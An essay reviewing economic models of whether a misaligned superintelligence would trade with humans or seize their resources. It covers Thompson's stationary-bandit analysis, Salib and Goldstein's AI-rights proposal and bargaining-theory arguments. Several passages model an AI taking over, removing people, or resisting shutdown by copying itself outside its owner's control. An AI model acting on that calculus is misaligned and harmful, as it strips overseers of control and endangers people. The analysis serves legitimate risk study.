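A small economics literature studies the choice between trading and taking. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer says people can make a living by producing things to exchange or by taking what others have produced. Both activities respond to costs and benefits, but he complains that economists have studied almost only production and exchange. Economists often cite Ronald Coase for the idea that people never pass up a chance for mutually beneficial exchange. Hirshleifer adds his "Machiavelli's Theorem", which holds that nobody passes up a chance to gain at someone else's expense.

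*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) gives a simple model in which each of two sides divides its resources between production and weapons. Everything they produce goes into one pool, and each side's chance of winning the pool equals its share of the weapons. The second row of the table shows the model's results when the sides have equal resources but one is four times as productive, so that they would produce 4 and 1 if they didn't have to arm.

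| | Resources the productive side spends on weapons | Resources the other side spends on weapons | Total output | Productive side gets, on average | Other side gets, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property | 0% | 0% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Insecure property, equal skill at fighting | 42% | 83% | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Insecure property, productive side's weapons 99 times as effective | 9% | 100% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.36 |

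Half of the possible output is lost, and the less productive side gets two-thirds of the rest. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) points out that this side has the comparative advantage in taking, because it gives up less output when it makes weapons. Skaperdas and Vaidya give the examples of knights and lords, who lived better than the peasants who fed them.

This assumes that both sides' weapons are equally good, so it may not favour people over a more productive AI. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also let one side's weapons be more effective. In the last row, the more productive side is also far better at fighting. It wins 90 per cent of the pool using 9 per cent of its resources, while the other side puts everything into defence and ends up with about a third of what it could have produced in peace.

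Hirshleifer noticed that the poorer side in a conflict often catches up with the richer one by putting a larger share of its resources into fighting, which he called the paradox of power. In his model, two equally productive sides with equally good weapons end up with the same income even if one starts out richer. But this is certain only if the poorer side starts with more than a third of the richer side's resources, because with less it may run out of things to turn into weapons. A superintelligence with a large enough economy would therefore stay richer than people even if it were no better at fighting.

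Models of trade assume that property is secure and that protecting it costs nothing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that where no higher authority exists, a contract means something only if the parties can enforce it themselves, which ultimately requires a credible threat of force. A shopkeeper can rely on a contract with a much stronger customer because the police and courts are stronger than both of them. If an AI were stronger than the police and courts, a title deed would protect its owner only as long as the AI had its own reasons to respect it. An AI that never stole might still persuade people to sell things they needed.

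Trade may bring no gains when property is insecure. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a small country that produces butter from labour and oil from land, where two groups fight over some of the land. Opening the country to trade can raise the price of oil. This makes land more valuable, so each group moves more workers from making butter to fighting over land. If all the land is in dispute and people spend equally on oil and butter, their formulas imply that exporting oil leaves the country worse off unless the world price is at least nine times the price at home. In the designs-and-repairs example, energy corresponds to oil. The more an AI can do with people's energy, the more reason it has to take that energy.

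A stronger party may also refuse to trade because trade would strengthen the weaker one. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a 2022 model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin in which the smaller of two countries gains relatively more from trade and arms more heavily than its size would suggest. If the larger country is large enough and expects a future conflict, it cuts off trade. In Ricardo's model, being small gets people a good price, but in this model it can lead the larger party to stop trading with them.

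### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Most disputes don't end in war. Fighting is destructive and risky, so both sides usually do better by agreeing to divide what they would have fought over. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, neither side accepts less than it would expect to get by fighting, so their weapons affect the terms even if nobody uses them.

People might therefore avoid a war with a superintelligence by giving up part of what they own. In the case where the AI gains more from seizure than from trade, people's energy and work are together worth 60 designs an hour to it. It expects to gain 40 by attacking, so it would accept any deal worth more than 40. That would leave people with less than 20, and they need 50 to survive, so they would starve even under a deal that both sides prefer to war.

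Richer people could survive such a deal, but the AI might come back for the rest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a longer future can make this problem worse. In a two-period version of their model, neither side can commit to staying disarmed, but the winner of a war in the first period never has to arm against the loser again, which gives both sides a reason to fight. If both sides value the second period as much as the first (a discount factor of 1) and weapons have the strongest effect the model allows, two evenly matched sides choose war whenever it would leave more than 80 per cent of the resources intact. If they care less about the future, they tolerate less destruction.

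### Colonists and Native Americans

Yudkowsky cites Native Americans as an example of people who lost their land despite trading. But Europeans traded with them for centuries, especially in furs and deerskins, so the history also shows that a stronger power can find trade worthwhile.

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked when settlers bought land from tribes and when they fought for it. According to The American Conservative, they concluded that the choice depended on the relative costs of buying and fighting. Better weapons on one side made fighting more likely. Bargaining was easier when a tribe's rights to its land were clear and other tribes recognised them.

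According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?*, treaties were common and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, but war became the usual way to settle disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* connects the change to the standing army established during the Mexican War in the 1840s. Before that, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The government signed far more treaties than there were battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties in the next three decades.

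On this account, fighting became less of a burden for the settlers because the army did it for them. The timing alone can't prove this, because the number of settlers and their demand for land were also growing. Counting treaties also overstates how much of the trade was voluntary. In 1835 a small faction of Cherokees signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the south-east, and the army later forced out those who had refused to leave.

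The history of treaties with Native Americans shows why it is risky to rely on a record of peaceful dealings. Treaties were the norm for decades before war replaced them, and the shift didn't require Native Americans to lose their comparative advantage. A misaligned AI would also have reason to trade while it was too weak to win a fight, so years of peaceful trade would be little evidence of what it would do once it could win.

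In one respect, people might be safer than the Native Americans were. Settlers could farm the land themselves as soon as they had it, whereas an early superintelligence might still need people to run its power stations and chip factories. Until it could run these without people, war would threaten its supply of electricity and chips.

### Ants

Critics of the trade argument often say that people don't trade with ants. In an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace attributes this to poor communication with ants rather than their weakness. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire a colony. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she estimates that a small cafeteria's floor has less than 50 grams of crumbs. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human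 cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

These are rough guesses, but they support Grace's claim that weak creatures can have something to sell. She adds that people could take almost none of this by force, since killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs. The gain from trade would be positive and the value of seizure close to zero, so by the test, people would trade if they could.

Grace notes two differences between people's position and the ants'. An AI could talk to people, which removes the main obstacle to trade. But ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an AI may eventually be able to do everything that people can. She thinks people might still be useful for some niche tasks for a while, because an AI could become very powerful before it learned to do all their work. She answers the objection that an AI's ideas would be too far above ours for any conversation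 by pointing out that an offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you" needs very few shared ideas.

Grace imagines ants agreeing to leave a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden. This is a bargain under threat, better for the ants than poison and less trouble for the owner. But people own something a superintelligence might want much more than crumbs. When builders want the ground under an ants' nest, they dig it up, and they probably would even if the ants could talk. At best, they would pay the ants to move first. People could accept a similar offer only if they had somewhere to go, and an AI that wanted all the sunlight would leave them nowhere on Earth.

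## Can self-interest restrain an AI that no one can punish?

An AI that nobody can punish may still have a reason not to take everything, because people who have lost everything will produce less for it to take next year. The economist Henry Thompson makes the fullest case that this incentive would restrain a superintelligence. The misaligned AI in his model wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson considers this AI in four situations.

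| Situation | Why the AI might hold back | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | It would lose more from the punishment than it gained | Punishing costs people more than the theft |
| People can flee to a rival AI | They would take future output with them | The AI is too impatient |
| One AI rules everyone | People would produce less in future | The AI is too impatient |
| The AI has one chance to take | People produce very little until it pays them | The AI gains more by ignoring them than by waiting for the goods |

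Economists had written little on the subject. Thompson names one exception, Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that a paperclip-making AI might not try to seize everything because it might be unable to control the other AIs it sent to do so. Thompson considers the harder case, in which the AI can control those AIs.

### Punishment and flight

In the first situation, the AI can steal but cannot escape the government. The government can fine it, limit its electricity and compute, or cut off its internet access. The AI gains most from an unpunished theft, less from buying the zinc, and least from a punished theft, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment.

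But in Thompson's first model, people punish a theft only if punishing it costs them less than tolerating it. If a theft costs them 10 and punishing it costs 15, they do nothing. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime. An AI that understood this could steal a little at a time. Real governments often punish small thefts at a loss to deter later ones, but the model has only one round.

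Once the AI is stronger than any government, trying to punish it only adds to people's losses. They may still be able to move some of their zinc production to an area that an equally strong AI controls. That AI would also steal from them, but it might take less, for example because it needs less zinc. If the local AI takes everything, people leave for good and it collects little from then on, whereas they stay if it takes a moderate amount. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

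Fleeing an AI protects only what people can take with them. People can move their skills and some of their machinery, but an AI that mainly wanted their ore, farmland or sunlight would lose little when they left. The AIs might also agree not to compete for people.

### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

In the third situation, people have nowhere to go. Thompson takes his argument for restraint from Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had read that most people under the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang in the 1920s preferred him to roving bandits, even though the bandits soon moved on and he stayed to tax people heavily year after year.

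Olson argues that a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves away has a stake in what his victims produce, which he calls an encompassing interest. If the bandit takes only part of their output, they have a reason to work and invest, and he collects more in the long run. He also gains by preventing murder and by paying for public works when his share of the added income exceeds their cost. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not to a wolf.

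The ruler's interests still differ from his subjects'. If he collects a third of any extra income, he stops spending on public works once another dollar would add less than three dollars to national income. He also raises taxes until a further increase would bring in less revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 with no tax, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax. Revenue is highest when the tax is 50 per cent. People then produce 50 and keep 25, and the ruler leaves them that much only because taking more would reduce his revenue.

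The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that settled bandits are much better than roving ones. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising firm, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection is weaker against Thompson's argument than against Olson's, because an AI that cared only about paperclips would probably calculate more like a firm than those dictators did.

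Thompson suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by capping its share of output, so that people would be willing to produce more. Olson explains why such promises from human rulers are never fully credible. No judge can overrule an absolute ruler, so his subjects have to allow for the chance that he will change his mind. Olson finds no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts.

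### How much patience is enough?

Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *T* what it gets each period by taxing people, and *s* what it can take in each later period from people it has already robbed. The discount factor *δ* is the weight it puts on next period's payoff, between 0 and 1. Taxing people for ever is worth

*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *δ*)

and taking everything now, then whatever people produce later, is worth

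*S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Taxing is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

The same condition applies when people can flee to a rival. In that case *s* is low because people have moved production elsewhere, whereas under a single ruler it is low because they have less reason to produce.

Thompson gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the condition works.

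| Taking everything now (*S*) | Tax each period (*T*) | Later takings after theft (*s*) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 30 | 10 | 0.96 |

In the first row, an AI with a discount factor of 0.8 values taxation at 150 and theft at 140, so it taxes. At 0.7, taxation is worth 100 and theft 123, so it steals. In the second row, people would produce nothing after a theft, which makes them somewhat safer. In the last row, they have built up much more wealth that the AI could seize at once, and only a very patient AI would choose not to.

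Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future.

But an AI that expects to last a long time may not expect to control the same people for long. Olson points out that a ruler who may lose his territory in a war becomes less patient about that territory, even if he expects to keep power somewhere. Suppose an AI values all years equally but has a 25 per cent chance each year of losing its human subjects to a rival. Its effective discount factor for their output is 0.75, so with the numbers in the first row it would take everything. So although a rival AI protects people who can flee to it, it can make things worse for people who can't.

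The AI's patience also depends on the return it could earn by investing what it stole. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns 40 per cent a year after full automation. An AI that could invest at that rate would value 140 next year the same as 100 now, which gives a discount factor of 0.71 however long the AI expected to live.

### Removing people

In Thompson's model, people keep living and producing something even after the AI takes everything they have. Thompson acknowledges the concern that an AI might want the resources people use, but his model doesn't let the AI remove people and use those resources itself.

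Suppose removal costs the AI 50 once, and people's land and energy then yield 40 each period, starting immediately. Removal is worth 40/(1 − *δ*) − 50, while taxing is still worth 30/(1 − *δ*). Removal is therefore at least as good as taxing if

10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 50

which means a discount factor of at least 0.8. Neither this option nor its numbers come from Thompson. They illustrate how his result could change.

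| Discount factor | Value of taxing people | Value of taking everything | Value of removing people | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 123 | 83 | Takes everything |
| 0.79 | 143 | 138 | 140 | Taxes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 190 | 350 | Removes people |
| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | 750 | Removes people |

An AI that removes people gives something up now in return for a later gain, so removal is more attractive to a patient AI. With these numbers, the AI taxes people only if its discount factor is between 0.78 and 0.8.

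The range is so narrow because of the particular numbers chosen. If removal cost 500, the AI would prefer it to taxation only with a discount factor above 0.98. But a sufficiently patient AI will always remove people if their resources yield more than the tax, and will never do so if they yield less. Patience therefore protects people only if their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use.

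In a footnote, Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the value of human work. He supposes that the AI is better than people at producing zinc but has more valuable uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. The AI then does better by leaving the zinc to people, and their output becomes the tax base that the AI wants to preserve.

This shows that human output has some value to the AI, but not that it is worth more than what people use up. In the designs-and-repairs example, an hour of a person's work is worth 10 designs, while the energy that keeps the person alive for that hour is worth 50. The same comparison decided whether workers could live on their wages when AI owners bid up the price of energy. An AI ruler choosing between taxing people and removing them would have a lasting reason to keep someone only if that person could have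 supported themselves in that market. Owning energy would no longer protect anyone, because the AI could take it.

The footnote also assumes that if people did not produce the zinc, the AI would have to use its own scarce processing power to do so. But the AI could design a simple mining machine once and build many copies, much as farmers replaced their horses with tractors rather than pulling the plough themselves.

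Olson's own article contains an example of the problem. He argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. Stronger groups therefore had no encompassing interest in the people they could capture. Olson cites a survey of ethnographic accounts that found almost no mention of slaves in the simplest societies, though slavery was common in more advanced agricultural ones.

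*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more hopeful example. People could wipe out bees but have a selfish reason to protect them, because bees pollinate plants. This supports Thompson's claim that a much stronger party may look after a weaker one. But bees need few of the resources people want, and people still lack a cheap replacement for them. Farmers also fed and sheltered horses, but had less reason to once they no longer needed them.

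An AI that took over would probably lose the most by removing people soon afterward, while it still needed them to run mines, factories and power stations. It might tax them for years, build machines to replace them, and then find it more profitable to remove them, even if its discount factor stayed the same.

The removal option also affects Thompson's advice on how to design AIs. Some researchers suggest making AIs care only about the short term, because they might then be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since an impatient AI would steal where a patient one would tax. But if a patient AI would remove people, making it less patient could save their lives. Thompson's warning also applies to an AI that is already powerful, while the proposal is partly meant to stop AIs from seeking that power.

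Cowen shared the paper in November 2025 in the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, welcoming it as a contribution to a literature, not the final word. It seems to have received no published reply. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), published eight months before Cowen's post, reaches the opposite conclusion about an AI that takes over and does not care about people. That AI diverts all energy and materials to a good that does not keep people alive, such as paperclips. Even if it is not hostile to people, their chance of survival falls to zero as soon as it takes over. This scenario is based on the resources people need, while Thompson's model is based on what they produce. An AI deciding whether to keep people would have to compare the two.

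### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to take from people. This could happen if many powerful AIs had uncertain claims to the same zinc. The AI then has no future taxes to gain by holding back, but until it pays people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive.

Thompson bases this on Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of west central Africa in the second half of the 19th century. Caravans of typically 70 or 80 people travelled inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax to export. They controlled the supply of guns and were often stronger than the villages they visited. Villagers rarely travelled far, so they could neither escape nor pursue a caravan that robbed them.

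According to Leeson, villagers protected themselves by keeping few goods in stock and having traders pay in advance. The traders then waited months or even years for people to hunt elephants or collect rubber. A raid would have yielded little, because most of the goods had not been collected yet. Villagers often took payment in things they would soon use up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so the traders could not steal them back. A caravan that had paid in advance also wanted its debtors alive, so it had a reason to protect them from other caravans.

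In Thompson's version, people first choose whether to produce a surplus. If they do, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, the AI can steal what little there is, ignore them, or pay for future output. Thompson assumes the AI does better by ignoring them than by robbing them, because theft takes energy, compute and attention that it could use elsewhere.

Let *E* be the AI's gain from trade, *I* its payoff from ignoring people, and *δ* its discount factor. The goods arrive one period after payment, so the AI pays if *δE* ≥ *I*. If *E* is 20 and *I* is 15, it pays when *δ* is at least 0.75. Otherwise it leaves people to live at subsistence.

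Thompson treats this situation as the bleakest of the four. But if the AI is patient enough, it pays people for their zinc, whereas an AI ruler gives its subjects nothing in return for their taxes. Those subjects might do better if they too could refuse to produce, but they have no choices in Thompson's third model.

The African evidence supports the idea that weaker producers can trade with people strong enough to rob them. Angola's legal exports from the remote interior reached almost $4 million a year by the end of the century. Leeson relies on reports by about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. These reports also describe caravans plundering villages that had no guns, so payment in advance did not protect everyone.

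It worked particularly badly when traders wanted slaves, because they could seize the villagers themselves. Consistent with his explanation, Leeson finds few mentions of credit agreements in the first half of the nineteenth century, but many of traders paying in advance in the second half, after Angola's slave trade became illegal in 1836 and ivory, rubber and wax became more important.

Villages that held much of their wealth in livestock or slaves were also harder to protect. They demanded tribute from visiting traders before doing business. Patient traders paid because they expected to gain from trade, and the tribute helped cover losses to impatient traders who came to plunder. People facing many AIs might charge a similar fee, but only AIs that wanted to trade would pay it.

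Refusing to work protects people from an AI that wants things they haven't made yet, but zinc ore and the land people live on already exist. If the AI can mine the ore itself for less than it would pay people to do so, their refusal to work gives it no reason to leave the ore alone. Even people who produce only enough to live on use land and energy. Thompson's assumption that the AI would rather ignore them than rob them is reasonable if it wants only their small stock of zinc, but much less so if it wants their land or energy.

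### Slavery and indifference

Thompson also considers an AI that enslaves people. He argues that the logic of taxation still applies, because an owner who wants as much output as possible over many years has to keep workers productive. A patient AI would give them food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract, and would avoid torture that reduced their output.

This gives the owner a reason to avoid wasteful cruelty, but not to care for everyone. It would have no reason to feed someone too old or ill to work again, unless neglecting that person made others less productive. It would also have no reason to keep more workers than it could use profitably.

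Finally, Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI that does not want human resources. It has little reason to steal but might still harm people as a side effect of its work, for example through pollution. Thompson draws on Ronald Coase's argument that people can pay someone to stop a harmful activity if the costs of making and enforcing the agreement are low enough. The more harm the AI causes, the more reason people have to find a way to pay it to stop.

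But people can't offer an AI more just because it would harm them more. Suppose an AI's solar collectors block the sunlight that a person needs to grow food, and the energy lets the AI make 50 designs an hour. In exchange for the sunlight, the person can offer repairs worth at most 10 designs an hour to the AI. The AI would lose 40 designs an hour by accepting, even though the person will die without the sunlight. If the AI needs nothing from people, the repairs may be worth nothing to it.

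## Would property and contract rights for AIs make peace pay?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein study a weaker AI than Thompson's superintelligence, which has nothing to fear from people. Theirs is an AGI of roughly human power that might win or lose a war against humanity. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), they propose giving such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that both sides could then gain more from trade than from war.

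### Why each side attacks first

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If an AGI shares 40 per cent of a company's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company has good reason to switch off or retrain the AGI. Either would stop the AGI from achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Police, courts and governments would then side with the company. The company would benefit from a better AI, but the AGI might retaliate against anyone who could help the company.

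Salib and Goldstein treat humanity and the AI as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. Switching off or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humanity. A player that attacks tries to disable its opponent permanently, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
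| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone too. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising not to attack doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

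The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on how strong the AI is. People could switch off a weak AI, while a very strong AI could win with so little loss that it would prefer war to peace.

### Why a right not to be shut down is not enough

Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, since it already expects people to shut it down. A law against shutting it down would give it something to lose, but people could still force it to work for them.

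In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys such a law ends up with 1,500 and people end up with 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

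Such a right also requires people to give something up for as long as it lasts. The AI would therefore have reason to expect them to withdraw it, which would give it a reason to attack first.

### What small trades add

An ordinary sale has a similar problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest sale is worth 3 to each side, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5. The seller expects this and doesn't deliver, so each side gets 1. If the seller can sue, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

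A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But a court could enforce a contract in which people give an AI computing time in exchange for designing a vaccine. Such a trade makes both sides better off, unlike a right not to be shut down.

After 1,667 sales worth 3 each, both sides have earned 5,001, slightly more than they could get from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is wrong if the AI is too impatient. With a discount factor of *δ* from one trade to the next, trading for ever is worth

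3/(1 − *δ*)

which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, trading for ever is worth 3,000, so no number of extra trades would be enough. With one trade a day, the required discount factor is about 0.80 a year, which is not very demanding. With one trade a year, it would take extraordinary patience. Peace therefore depends on how much the two sides gain from trade each year, compared with what an attack would win.

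Even when peace pays better, both sides may still attack out of fear. Let *V* be the value of future trade to each side and *q* the chance that the other side is about to attack. Trading is worth (1 − *q*)*V* on average, and attacking is worth 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better only if

*q* < (*V* − 5,000)/(*V* − 4,000)

| Number of future trades | Value of trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
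|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

With 1,667 trades ahead, even a slight suspicion is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that war is still possible, and they suggest granting AIs rights early to reduce the fear. While AIs are still weak, people could force them to work for nothing. Paying them instead would cost people something, so it would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

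### What people would have to sell

People could begin by selling resources that the AI values more than they do, but that trade ends once the AI has bought those resources. After that, people would need to sell their labor.

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. If it is short of chips, it may still hire people to do the maintenance so that it can use its chips to look for primes. It could pay them with something like a vaccine formula. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it does better by taking the world's power supply and letting people starve.

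This is Smith's AI-specific constraint again, and Salib and Goldstein cite him. They suggest that a more powerful AI might remove the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. Even then, people's work would have to be worth more to the AI than the resources those people used.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) raised the possibility that wages could fall below subsistence or that jobs could be too hard to explain to people. Salib agreed that both could happen. He said it was important that neither humans nor AIs find it obvious that human comparative advantage will soon run out.

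If both sides knew when trade would end, peace could break down long before then. The AI would gain by attacking once fewer than 1,667 trades remained. People would therefore want to attack just before that point, and the AI just before them, and so on until neither had a reason to wait. Salib told Filan that people should be "medium worried" about this. He thought an end two million years away might not matter, but one in the near future would.

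The appendix to *AI Rights for Human Safety* seems to avoid the problem, because it finds that peace is the better choice in a game of only three rounds. Each trade there is worth 4, and a surprise attack is worth 10. An AI that trades three times gets 12, but one that trades twice and then attacks would get 18 if it kept its earnings. Peace is better only because the model sets an attacker's total at 10, whatever it earned before. But an AI that had already used its computing time to find primes would still have them after going to war, so the argument works only if trade has no foreseeable end.

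### Why these rights and not others

An AI has little reason to trade if its owner can confiscate what it earns, so it needs property rights as well as contract rights. It also needs the right to sue people who damage it or its property, because otherwise they could force it to accept a bad deal by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all these rights.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs rights to self-improvement, unlimited copying and comprehensive privacy. The first two could make AIs much stronger very quickly, and privacy could hide how strong they were. Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about voting rights, noting that foreign companies can enforce contracts without a vote.

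They also want to attach duties to the rights. A law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to record how they use their compute. Once an AI owned something, courts could fine it for a small offence and take more for a serious one.

The package would be a radical change for AI companies. An AI could refuse to work for its maker, and the maker could not simply switch it off. Filan suggested that companies might then stop building such AIs. In response, Salib proposed that an AI could owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had received 100 times their investment.

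Getting governments to agree might also be difficult. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that people will see an AI's attempts to gain freedom as a sign of dangerous goals, and that they will call for more safety measures.

### If AIs came to own nearly everything

AIs that can work day and night, copy themselves and keep their earnings might eventually own almost everything. They could use that wealth to buy weapons and political influence, or to make themselves more capable. Salib and Goldstein answer that a war may not be worthwhile even for AIs that could win it, because the winner would also lose the gains from trade. They hope that legal duties would stop AIs from turning wealth into military power.

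They argue that, at worst, rights would delay a war. But they admit that people might have won the earlier war and have no chance in the later one. Their claim that rights would probably reduce the danger also relies on the model's assumption that an AI strong enough to matter would almost certainly fight if it had no rights. If people could control such an AI in some other way, granting it rights could create a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

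In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs might leave people's property alone even if human work were worthless and people lived entirely on what they owned. Taking that property would weaken property rights in general and threaten the AIs' own wealth. Like Hanson's retiree, people would depend on laws that the AIs wanted for themselves.

This protection works only if AIs cannot exclude people from those laws without putting their own property at risk. The removal of the Cherokees was a similar exclusion, and it did not stop American settlers from relying on courts to protect their own land.

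### Why costly wars still happen

Suppose people and an AI each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources. On average, each would end up with 40 per cent. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 per cent.

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when such deals exist. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, summarises his two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve, which they may misrepresent, and they cannot always commit to keeping an agreement.

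In the example, if each side believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 56 per cent of the resources from war, and no division could give both that much. As Salib explained to Filan, uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal. If both sides agreed that the AI had a 60 per cent chance of winning, they could still find one.

Changes in power create a different problem. Suppose both sides know that the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year.

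| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI would accept | Least people would accept | Most people could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% this year | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% from next year | 72% | 8% | 28% |

If people fight now, they get 40 per cent a year on average. The AI could offer them everything this year to avoid a war, but from next year they could expect at most 28 per cent. Over six years, people would get the same total from accepting the offer as from fighting now, and over any longer period they do better by fighting now. The AI could prevent this by promising them 40 per cent for ever, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

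Salib and Goldstein say that rights to trade avoid this trap because trade makes both sides richer. In the example, they avoid it only if people's gains from trade are worth at least another 12 per cent of the world's resources each year. Trade could also speed up the shift in power. Filan imagined sending chips to an AI in return for medical treatment, and the AI using them to get better at war before it had provided the treatment.

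In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can increase suddenly. He proposes better measurement and a cap on improvements. He would also let AIs take part in democratic institutions, which goes further than his article with Salib.

### Would a settlement be good enough?

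Matthew Barnett forecasts that AGI could push wages below subsistence, but he is much more optimistic about peace. In April 2024, he wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that no individual AI was likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected misaligned AIs to seek legal rights and trade their labour for property.

He also argues that different goals are not enough to cause a war. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes the same case, noting that simple economic models already treat people as entirely misaligned with one another. People in those models trade because fighting would leave them worse off. Barnett lists disagreements about strength, promises that nobody can enforce, and goods that cannot be divided as the main causes of war between rational parties. He sees no good reason to expect any of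 them between people and AGI, so he disagrees with Goldstein about the first two.

Charles Dillon is willing to assume that an AGI able to wipe out humanity would rather negotiate, but he objects that people might do very badly in the negotiation. The AGI could exterminate them instead, so it would give them no more than it would lose by doing so. If it were certain to win a war that destroyed 2 per cent of the world's resources, people could demand at most 2 per cent.

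Barnett has suggested that people could live well on a tiny share. That may be true once AI has greatly expanded the economy, but Dillon is discussing the period before then. He estimates that housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take over 5 per cent of the world's land. Farming now takes 44 per cent of habitable land. The AGI would also want resources most urgently at the start, when it could use them to grow faster.

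People could improve their terms by threatening to destroy things the AGI wanted. Dillon doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons would be enough once the AGI was widely distributed. Salib and Goldstein suggest a more selective threat, using a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were attacked. Losing that production would hurt an AI much more than people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. But the threat would stop working once the AI had enough chips or factories that people couldn't reach.

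Barnett told Dillon he put the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at about 5 per cent, if AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. Dillon thinks even that risk is too high to justify hurrying. Barnett's definition of misalignment includes AIs whose values are fairly close to ours, so the risk from an AI indifferent to people would presumably be higher.

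### Trade and peace between states

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 survey by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade between states to peace as studies finding the opposite.

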